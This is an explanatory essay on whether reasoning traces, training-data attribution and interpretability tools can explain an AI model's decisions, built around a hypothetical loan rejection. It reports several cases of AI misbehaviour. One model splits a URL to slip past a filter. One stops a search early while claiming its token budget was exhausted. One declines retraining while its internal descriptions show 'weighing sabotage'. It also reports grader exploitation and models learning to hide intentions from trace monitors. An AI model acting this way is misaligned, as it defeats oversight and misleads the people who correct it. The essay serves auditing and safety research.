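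The study is limited to models that are tiny by current standards and to mathematics problems with a single short answer that a computer can check. For the model with thinking switched on, Du and colleagues left out traces of more than 600 steps because resampling them would have taken too much compute. The measure detects turning points, so a low score doesn't show that a step was unnecessary. If a strong model has to work out part of a logical expression and would do so correctly in every continuation, writing that part down has zero importance because it doesn't change the probability of the answer.

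### When the model settles on an answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to the right answer with when that answer appears in its trace. They ran nine open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning and general knowledge. At the end of each step, they used the model's activations to estimate the probability it assigned to the right answer, and counted anything above 0.3 as commitment. They also checked whether the right answer had appeared in the trace by then. The two measures agree on a step if both are positive or both are negative.

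Suppose a trace has ten steps, the internal measure turns positive at step 2, and the answer appears in the text at step 9. The measures agree on steps 1, 9 and 10 and disagree on the other seven, so agreement is 30%.

Agreement averaged 61.9% across the models and benchmarks, and it depended much more on the task than on the model. One model reached 91% on a logic benchmark with explicit rules, while another reached 4% on a planning benchmark. Li, Yang and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest type, 58% of the total, was steps in which the internal measure barely changed while the model kept writing. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had committed to its answer.

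They tested this interpretation by interfering with the traces. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut a trace at one of these steps than when they cut it at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps made practically no difference to accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Three language models that read only the traces mostly put these steps in a different category. As with Du and colleagues' critics, the text alone was a poor guide to its function.

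It is less clear that the 61.9% measures reasoning. The internal measure tracks the probability of the right answer, so it can't detect a model committing to a wrong one. A probability of 0.3 is hardly a firm decision, although the results were similar for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. The measure of the text is cruder still, because it counts the right answer even if the trace mentions it only as a possibility and moves on. The paper's main description of the 58% category requires only that the internal measure stay steady during a mismatch, so it could in principle have stayed low.

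Knowing when a model settled on an answer does not show why it chose that answer. If the loan model settles on rejection at step 2 because of missed payments but doesn't write about them until step 9, the trace gives the right reason late. If it settles on rejection at step 9 because of the postcode and writes at the same moment that the income is too low, the trace gives a false reason even though the timing matches. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only timing. Their interference tests support a narrower but still useful conclusion for an investigator, that much of what these models write has little effect on the answer.

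### Tasks that need written working

Most of the evidence so far concerns questions that a model could answer, or nearly answer, without writing anything. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) proposed treating the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as an account of the model itself. A model has to write down its partial results when a problem is too long for a single pass through its layers.

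METR repeated the hint tests with hints that were harder to use. A model can use a remark that an expert prefers B without working anything out, whereas if the hint is that the answer is the remainder when a long product is divided by four, a model that can't do the calculation in one pass has to write it down. When using the hint took complex reasoning of this kind, the traces were almost always faithful about it. METR also built a detector that identified the use of hints with high accuracy, even from traces that were unfaithful by the usual standard.

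Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In one experiment, as METR describes it, they gave a model a difficult science problem and told it to disguise its reasoning as being about another subject. A monitor checked for reasoning about the real subject. Neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could evade the monitor without help. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a study with consistent results. In that study, traces influenced answers more when problems required more computation and when developers had trained the models for reasoning, but model size alone didn't increase the traces' influence.

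Nwadike and colleagues argue that the trace is the best place to assess reasoning, provided that evaluators check whether it is faithful and whether its steps are valid. That seems right for problems that need a long search. One result from Li, Yang and colleagues appears to conflict with this, since agreement in timing tended to be lowest where writing a trace improved accuracy most. But this correlation was moderate and depended heavily on one planning benchmark. A trace can also contain the working a model needed even if it mentions the answer late.

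Models can do more and more tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do far more without any trace than earlier models could, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that the length of task it could manage this way had grown about tenfold. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, mostly because its traces were shorter or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of equal length, the gap closed on several tests, but not on all. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but even in its longer traces Astra gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion.

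Davies and Bearman describe a proposal for developers to publish a model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. Readers could at least use this figure to identify tasks that are too long for a model to do without writing out steps. A loan decision is almost certainly not too long, because a model can weigh 40 facts about an applicant in a single pass. The bank's traces are therefore the kind of text for which the evidence of faithfulness is weakest.

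### Asking the model to explain itself

The applicant could also ask the model why it rejected the application. The model would write this explanation after the decision, so the explanation, unlike a trace, can't have contributed to it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of carrying the one, but its activations indicated that it had estimated the total along one pathway while working out the last digit along another. The model may have learned its explanation from how people explain sums in its training text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes another finding from the same research, in which the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had already been given.

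Such explanations can still be useful. Davies and Bearman cite a study of 18 frontier models in which Harry Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. Explanations can also be tested with a method described in *Position* (2026), which changes the factors cited as decisive in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. If the loan model's explanation cites two missed payments, the bank can delete them and resubmit the application. A second rejection would show that the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. An approval would show that the missed payments mattered, though the postcode might have mattered as well. The bank can do this with black-box access, and the explanation suggests which of the 40 facts to try first.

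### Summaries in place of raw traces

The bank may not have the raw traces, because developers often withhold them and provide a summary instead. According to Davies and Bearman, developers have two good reasons for this. Competitors could use the traces to train their own models, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a summary can drop the hesitations, changes of direction and corrections that a monitor needs, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They argue this but do not measure it. An invented example shows how much could be lost. The raw trace might read, "Northside again, these usually go bad. Can't give that as the reason. Missed payments will do." An accurate-sounding summary would be that the model considered the applicant's payment history and found a high risk of default.

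In Young's experiments, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the raw traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are the text that users see. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, a log with only the final answers would have lost most of the mentions.

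Outside testers have learned things from raw traces that they could not easily have learned elsewhere. In simulated cybersecurity tests for the OpenAI card, the UK institute found that Astra often asked the user for permission to do something and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases the raw trace showed that Astra had recognised the messages as automated, whereas its actions alone could have been explained as a misunderstanding. Apollo Research had no access to the traces of Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra with an older model on how often each mentioned being tested.

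Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw traces to qualified third parties such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators embedded in the company. METR has already had such access for some models. Davies and Bearman also audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They rated all three as disclosing only part of what outsiders would need, both on access to traces and architecture and on faithfulness.

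### What an investigator gains from a kept trace

A bank can easily store traces. A trace of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, so a million decisions a day would produce about 40 gigabytes. Unlike activations, traces are hard to regenerate later.

An investigator should trust an incriminating trace much more than a reassuring one. If the nurse's trace mentions Northside as a reason for rejection, that is a strong lead. It isn't quite proof, since a model can write down a reason it didn't use, but the investigator can change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. If the trace mentions only missed payments, that is weak evidence that the postcode played no part, especially if the model could have made the decision without writing anything.

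If the investigator also had the right version of the weights, they could apply Du and colleagues' method to the case. They would have the model continue the nurse's trace 50 times from each step to see whether rejection was likely from the start or became likely at a particular sentence. The investigator would then know where to look, though the sentence itself might not explain the change.

The value of a model's traces as evidence of its reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. Suppose a grader reads the traces during training and deducts a point whenever one mentions a postcode. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using postcodes or by using them without mentioning them, and the grader can't tell the difference. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that penalising bad intentions in a trace can teach a model to hide them while the behaviour continues.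 After such training, a log full of unobjectionable traces would be almost worthless as evidence, and a reader who didn't know about the grader would have no way to see that.

OpenAI writes that it is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure of this sort on Astra's traces. This is only partial assurance, because Astra's ability to control what it writes in its traces increased during reinforcement learning anyway, for reasons OpenAI is still investigating. A developer can also put pressure on traces unintentionally, for example by rewarding short ones.

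Outsiders can rarely check claims about training pressure, as Davies and Bearman note, and developers are reluctant to reveal details of their training. This information therefore belongs in the development record, where a regulator or court could ask for it. The record should state whether any grader saw the traces, at which stages, and what it rewarded or penalised, including length. It should also include checkpoints from before and after those stages, so that someone can run the same faithfulness tests on both and see whether the traces became less informative.

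## Whether training history explains a model's decisions

If the bank and its supplier had kept a full development record, the nurse's lawyer could look up what the model learned from and what its graders rewarded. Suppose the record shows that the bank fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) using 50,000 old decisions by loan officers, who had turned down most applicants from Northside. The lawyer would have a good idea of why the model tends to reject people from Northside, but would not know how it processed the nurse's application.

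### Two explanations of one rejection

A historical explanation of a decision describes how the model came to be disposed to make it, while a mechanistic explanation describes what the model computed when making it. The officers' old decisions are part of the historical explanation for the nurse's rejection. The mechanistic explanation might be that the model used her postcode to estimate her home's value and treated a low value as a sign that she would default.

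An investigator can know how a model was trained without knowing how it reaches its decisions, or the reverse. The researchers who trained networks to do clock arithmetic knew exactly what data and code they had used, but still had to examine the networks' scores and internal values to find out which had learned the Clock algorithm and which the Pizza algorithm. Conversely, an analyst might find an internal signal for Northside that lowers an applicant's score without knowing whether the model learned it from loan officers or from news stories on the web.

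A complete record, including the order of the data and the random seeds, would let an engineer repeat the training and get nearly the same model, but repeating the training would not explain why either model makes the decisions it does.

The training history is still useful. If the bank can establish that the officers' decisions caused the pattern, it can remove those decisions from the training data and retrain the model, even if it never learns the mechanism.

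### Estimating the effect of one training example

The direct test is to train the model again without a particular example and see whether the decision changes. Testing all 50,000 examples this way would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without any retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of an example *z* on some quantity *f* as:

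*I* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *f* could be the log-probability that the model rejects the nurse. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example. Its gradient, ∇*L*, is the direction in weight space that increases this loss fastest, so the minus sign gives the direction in which training on the example pushes the weights. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse makes the estimated shift small in directions where moving the weights would sharply increase the loss on the other examples. ∇*f* converts the shift in the weights into a change in *f*. For one example added to *N* others, the estimated change is *I*/*N*.

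The formula works well on a model with a single weight. Suppose the model predicts the same repayment delay for everyone, and the 100 applicants in its training data repaid 20 days late on average. With squared error as the loss, the best weight is 20. If the bank adds an applicant who was 121 days late, the formula predicts that the weight will rise by (121 − 20)/100 = 1.01. The new average is 21, so the true rise is 1.

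The formula is derived for a model whose training has reached a single best set of weights. Large networks don't meet this condition, because developers usually stop training earlier and many sets of weights would do equally well. Grosse and colleagues explain that the estimate then approximates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model slightly to fit the example while keeping its weights and other outputs close to where they were. That can differ a lot from what would have happened if the model had never seen the example. The researchers expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training.

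It also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 52 billion weights, the largest they studied, the Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used an approximation that treats each layer separately. They also needed a gradient for every training passage they considered, and had only enough compute to search a fraction of the pre-training data. They didn't cover fine-tuning, where the loan officers' decisions would be.

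Grosse and colleagues' best-known example is a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers concluded that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The passages make imitation more plausible, but a model could also have learned to plan for its survival from stories like these. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so an investigator is unlikely to find a single document that explains a decision.

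### Testing the estimates

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions identify the training data responsible for a model's answers. They trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on all the text, and the other on the same text without the sentences that had a particular property, such as containing a certain grammatical construction or both halves of a fact. If only the first model gave the right answers, the removed sentences were probably responsible. The researchers then counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores had that property.

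| Property | Share of the top ten with the property, at best |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar sentences | 86% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?", and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 30% |
| Facts, such as which city is a country's capital | 35% in a mixed collection of texts, 26% in Wikipedia |

An ordinary keyword search found the sentences with "himself" and "herself" perfectly. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that one method ranked in its top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. A model may learn a fact partly from sentences that don't state it, so these results aren't necessarily mistakes, but an investigator has to work out what each sentence contributed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical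 AGI Safety and Security*, note that these methods don't distinguish an example that affected a model's style from one that affected its knowledge or reasoning.

The scores in the table come from comparing each sentence's influence on a right answer with its influence on a wrong one. For two of the four grammatical properties, measuring influence on the right answer alone was not enough. Needing a second answer is less of a problem for a loan decision, because an analyst can always compare "reject" with "approve".

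Anyone who relies on an estimate should confirm it by retraining, which takes a lot of computation even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 processor-hours for such checks, which showed that removing influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of changing the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over the nurse's loan, the bank and the nurse might each hire an expert, and the two experts might use different methods and blame different data.

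### Searching for shared wording

Ai2 offers a much faster tool for its open Olmo models. The tool, described by Liu, Blanton and colleagues in *OLMoTrace* (2025), finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps the 23 stretches with the least common combinations of words and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because Ai2 sorted the text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words.

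This is useful for checking where a claim might have come from. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open a web page in the training data with the same words. But Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as the cause of the answer. If the nurse's rejection mentions "a history of missed payments", the tool might find that phrase in a guide to banking. The model could have written the phrase even if the guide had not been in its training data, and could have rejected her because of her postcode.

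Exact matching also misses a lot. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks the matches into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so the full passage it highlights may never appear in the training data.

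*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's moral judgments. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision's share was bound to be small because a decision takes up few words, but someone in the nurse's position wants to trace the decision.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known test of whether access to training data helps investigators is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. One flaw was that it gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

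Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried to get the model to reveal the objective in conversation, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often recognise. The fourth team could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, and it did not find the objective. Shah and colleagues conclude that success depended heavily on access to samples of the data.

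That is probably right, but the comparison between teams is weak evidence for it. The fourth team lacked both the data and the weights, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered. It was also the only such team, and if one of the four was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. A better design would give several teams the data without the weights and several others the weights without the data.

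Marks and colleagues planted the objective by training the model on documents that described the flaws, which also helped anyone who could search the data. A developer whose model picks up an objective by accident won't have such documents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later found in *AuditBench* that models trained on descriptions of a hidden behaviour are easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. The teams were also looking for a general objective, so a team that found it could say what the model had learned to aim for, but would need further tests to say whether that objective produced a particular answer.

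### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

An investigator can also have the right data and misjudge its effect on the model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, written in reply to requests that hadn't asked for it. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. Models trained on 6,000 examples of secure code didn't misbehave in this way. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security course.

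Later work found the same effect, called emergent misalignment, with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after the model was fine-tuned on risky financial data.

Someone reading the 6,000 examples could easily have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but not that it would praise dictators. If the developer had kept the code but not the requests, the reader couldn't have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

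In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between training examples and a model's later harmful answers that people can't see by reading the examples. They calculated the direction in which each example would push the model's weights, and compared this with the push from the harmful answers. A random insecure example resembled the harmful answers more than a random secure one did in 86.5% of pairs for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. The method finds some connection, though for Qwen it is too weak to identify individual examples with any confidence. It also requires the investigator to know about the harmful answers first.

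The same method is fast enough to use on large fine-tuning datasets. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight processors, then removed the 20% that pushed most strongly towards unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest resisted one kind of attack better than models trained on data that a language model had filtered by reading it. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems, which few readers would have thought dangerous.

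It is still unclear why the insecure code had such broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. If that account is right, the 6,000 examples strengthened something the model had already learned, and a record that begins with fine-tuning would miss the earlier training in which the model learned it.

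Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent the data implies or to the training process itself, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the question open. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data. Response length largely explained why a few good examples appeared to fix the models almost at once.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

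A careful reader of the data in the insecure code experiment would have seen that something was wrong with it, but Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning.

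*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. Instructing the teacher to love an animal has nearly the same effect on it as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. The student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the numbers the teacher writes. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote those numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. This mechanism would also explain why preferences rarely pass between different models, since each model represents concepts in its own way. Researchers could explain the training data's effect only after they had looked inside the models.

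The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. With a moderately sized add-on, the chance that a student's answer mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. With a much larger add-on, the chance was only 10.3%, and when they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also mostly depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions as in training. Without them, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%, so a developer who tested the student under different instructions could easily have missed the preference.

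Even someone who knew about the teacher might wrongly predict what the student learns. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. But both kinds of student came to represent unrelated images as closer to crimson. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can sometimes pass through the scores a model gives as a judge, even if that model writes none of the training text.

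A record of synthetic data should therefore state which model wrote the data, what instructions it was given, and which model scored the answers. Nief and colleagues' results give some reason to think ordinary pre-training, which adjusts all the weights, is less vulnerable, but they tested only fine-tuning.

### What a series of checkpoints adds

Checkpoints let an investigator find out when a behaviour appeared. The bank could run the nurse's application through saved versions of the model, once with her postcode and once with another. If the postcode makes no difference at the first of 1,000 checkpoints but does at the last, the bank could test the middle one and keep halving the range. This would locate the change in about ten steps, as long as the effect doesn't come and go.

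In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic used checkpoints to date an ability in this way. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, models with at least two layers abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. During the same period they formed "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Models with one layer, which can't form these components, showed no jump. The checkpoints showed when the ability appeared and helped identify induction heads as a good candidate for its mechanism, but the researchers also had to look inside the models.

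Two changes can coincide during training by chance, so it takes an experiment to show that one contributes to the other. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested eleven small models at successive checkpoints. As pre-training went on, teacher models became better at passing on a preference for dogs through lists of numbers, and the first number in their answers became less varied. To test whether the choice of numbers carried the preference, the researchers replaced every number in the teachers' lists with a random draw from the first numbers the teachers tended to choose. Across four traits, the altered lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so the choice of numbers accounted for much of the transfer but usually not all of it.

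The data a model saw just before a behaviour appeared may not be the main cause, because earlier training may have made the model prone to that behaviour. A checkpoint saved before the change lets developers test this without retraining from scratch. The bank could return to the version it had before fine-tuning, repeat that stage without the officers' decisions on Northside, and resubmit the nurse's application. If the model now approved her, and did so again when the bank repeated the stage with different random seeds, her lawyer would have strong evidence that those decisions led to the rejection. The lawyer still wouldn't know whether the original model had used her postcode to estimate the value of her home or to guess her ethnicity.

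## What inspection of a model's internal states adds

What the model computed while processing the nurse's application determines whether it used her postcode to estimate the value of her home or to guess her ethnicity. A bank that has kept the weights, the code and the exact application can repeat that computation, apart from small rounding differences, and inspect every intermediate value. In that sense the weights are a full record of the mechanism, but the lawyer can't tell from them by themselves how the model used the postcode.

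An explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow, and it should help that person predict what the model would do in other cases. Reading the K2 flagship's 379 billion weights at one per second would take about 12,000 years. The numbers also have no labels, unlike the variable that an engineer named "income" in the bank's old program. In a trained network, a single activation is usually involved in many unrelated concepts, and a concept such as income is spread over many activations. Researchers use interpretability tools to try to recover the labels.

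### Four tools

| Tool | Input | Output | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, and examples with and without one concept | A score for how strongly the concept is present | The model may not use what the probe detects |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large amount of text | A list of active "features", which people or models then label | It may have no feature for the concept that matters |
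| Attribution graph | One prompt and the model's answer | A diagram of how features influence each other and the answer | It describes a simplified copy of the model |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A short description in words | The description may be partly invented |

A probe looks for a concept that the analyst has chosen in advance. One simple way to build it is to run pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference, *v*, is a direction. The analyst subtracts the average activation, *m*, from a new activation, *h*, and measures how closely the result points the same way as *v*:

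score = (*h* − *m*)·*v* / (|*h* − *m*| |*v*|)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the activations average (1, 2) for applications with an ordinary postcode and (4, 6) for those with a Northside one, *v* is the difference, (3, 4). A new activation that differs from the average by (8, 6) scores 0.96, and one that differs by (4, −3) scores zero.

The nurse's application includes her postcode, so a high score would not be surprising. The analyst can test whether the model uses this information by steering, which means subtracting some of *v* from the activations while the model processes her application. If the model then approves her, the postcode probably mattered. But *v* contains everything the model associates with Northside, which could include both house prices and ethnicity, so the test would not answer the lawyer's question.

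A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a short list of features from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the activation from that list. Its training minimises

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*Σ*fᵢ*

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and *λ* sets the penalty for using many features at once. An analyst labels a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. If one feature responded to cheap housing and another to ethnic minorities, the lawyer could check which was active for the nurse and steer each one separately. Whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild stays unexplained.

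Attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2025, trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. To build them, the researchers replaced parts of a model with more interpretable features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. Such tests are important because the graph describes the model with the replaced parts, not the original. The finding about how the same model adds 36 and 59 also came from this method. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

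A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training rewards both for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. But training does not reward the description for being true, and it can include invented details as long as the second copy can still rebuild the activation accurately. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers an analyst's questions about an activation.

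### What Anthropic found inside Mythos 5

Anthropic (2026) combined probes with a natural language autoencoder for its card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. During most of post-training, it ran probes on every transcript for dishonesty, cheating for reward, emotions and awareness of being tested. Claude sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the worst. A Claude-based investigator then used the autoencoder to look for places where the activations didn't match the written reasoning.

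In one test, Mythos 5's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web address. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into fragments so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. The autoencoder described those tokens as "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another case, a user asked for an exhaustive search, but the model stopped after one query. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a token budget about to run out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left.

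The filter example is convincing partly because there is little innocent reason to split a web address that way, so the action is itself evidence. Other examples depend on the descriptions alone. When an investigator asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining, it calmly declined and wrote that it would not sabotage anything, but the descriptions included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns that a conversation about autonomy and retraining could produce such words even if the model had not adopted the idea. Anthropic also doesn't treat the descriptions in general as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. By themselves, they indicate that the model associates its situation with a concept, but not that it reasons about the concept or acts on it.

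Anthropic never used probe scores directly as a training signal, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed. This matters because, as with reasoning traces, training against a probe could have taught the model to evade it.

### Awareness of being graded

The card's most detailed internal finding concerns coding tasks used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model's activations represented a grader, even when its written reasoning didn't mention one. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens that the model had written in each transcript and generated descriptions of their activations. Claude then judged whether the transcript showed unspoken awareness of a grader. Claude also separated "nominal" awareness, where the model only notes that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, where it considers how its actions will look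 to the grader.

Anthropic had already sorted its coding tasks by how easily a model could exploit the grader. Awareness was more common in the high-risk group, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. The card shows the rates in charts, and a company blog by Digital Applied (2026) puts them at about 24% of episodes in the high-risk group, with 6% exploitative. Nearly all of this awareness was absent from the written text, and a monitor that searched the reasoning for references to non-existent instructions flagged far fewer episodes.

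Because the descriptions can be wrong, the researchers checked them with probes built from pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence said that the assistant's code would be graded. In the high-risk group, transcripts that the first method had flagged scored higher on the probes. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders but couldn't measure grader awareness with them. They suspected that the autoencoders had no suitable features, or that their way of interpreting the features was inadequate.

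Anthropic then used steering to test whether the awareness affected behaviour. It suppressed the awareness along three directions and compared the results with those from a control direction, taken from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station. With the awareness suppressed, the model was less likely to present minor choices as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its behaviour also scored lower. The effects were mainly on presentation, though Anthropic didn't measure other effects precisely. It saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

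Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of real internal use. This suggests that the model may present its work differently in training and in use partly because it represents a grader only in training. But when the researchers rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, the habits became less common while grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else also contributed. All of this work used a version of Mythos 5 other than the released one, and Anthropic cautions that the differences could change the results considerably.

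The related findings on awareness of being tested are less certain. Anthropic measured it with probes, with the autoencoder, and by asking the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to have been a test. Each method distinguished tests from real use, but the methods agreed only weakly on which transcripts showed the most awareness. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy. Suppressing one direction made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. However, some control directions with no relevant meaning had effects of similar size on misbehaviour, so the increase is weak evidence that awareness of the test had been limiting misbehaviour.

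Claude also appears at nearly every stage of these studies, as the model being examined, the basis of the tool that describes it, and the judge of that tool's descriptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* made this objection to an earlier card, arguing that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. The probes partly address this problem because they don't depend on another model's wording.

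### Whether other cards repeat the finding

Anthropic had already reported unspoken grader awareness before June, in a section of its April card for Claude Mythos Preview. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the finding, but through examples. In one, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well, encouraging the user to rely on friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a grader, but the autoencoder described one passage as "a reward-model scoring example".

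Anthropic took all the activations in that analysis from an early snapshot of the model, mostly from transcripts its monitoring had already flagged, so the examples don't show how common the awareness was. The September card gives rates only for awareness the model put into words. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model mentioned a grader in most long coding episodes, though the prompt hadn't mentioned one. In alignment-related tasks, the rate was around 5% at the end of training. These figures can't be compared with June's, so a reader can't tell whether unspoken awareness rose or fell. The November figures that cheema discussed don't help because they concern awareness of being tested.

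Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the June card. Reproducing the findings about the model's internal states would be even harder, because it would require the model's weights.

### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

Examples in a card show that a tool can find something, but not how often it misses something, because nobody has a list of everything Mythos 5 is disposed to do. AuditBench, from February 2026, avoids this problem by using models trained to have known behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One assistant flattered every user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third invented citations about AI safety.

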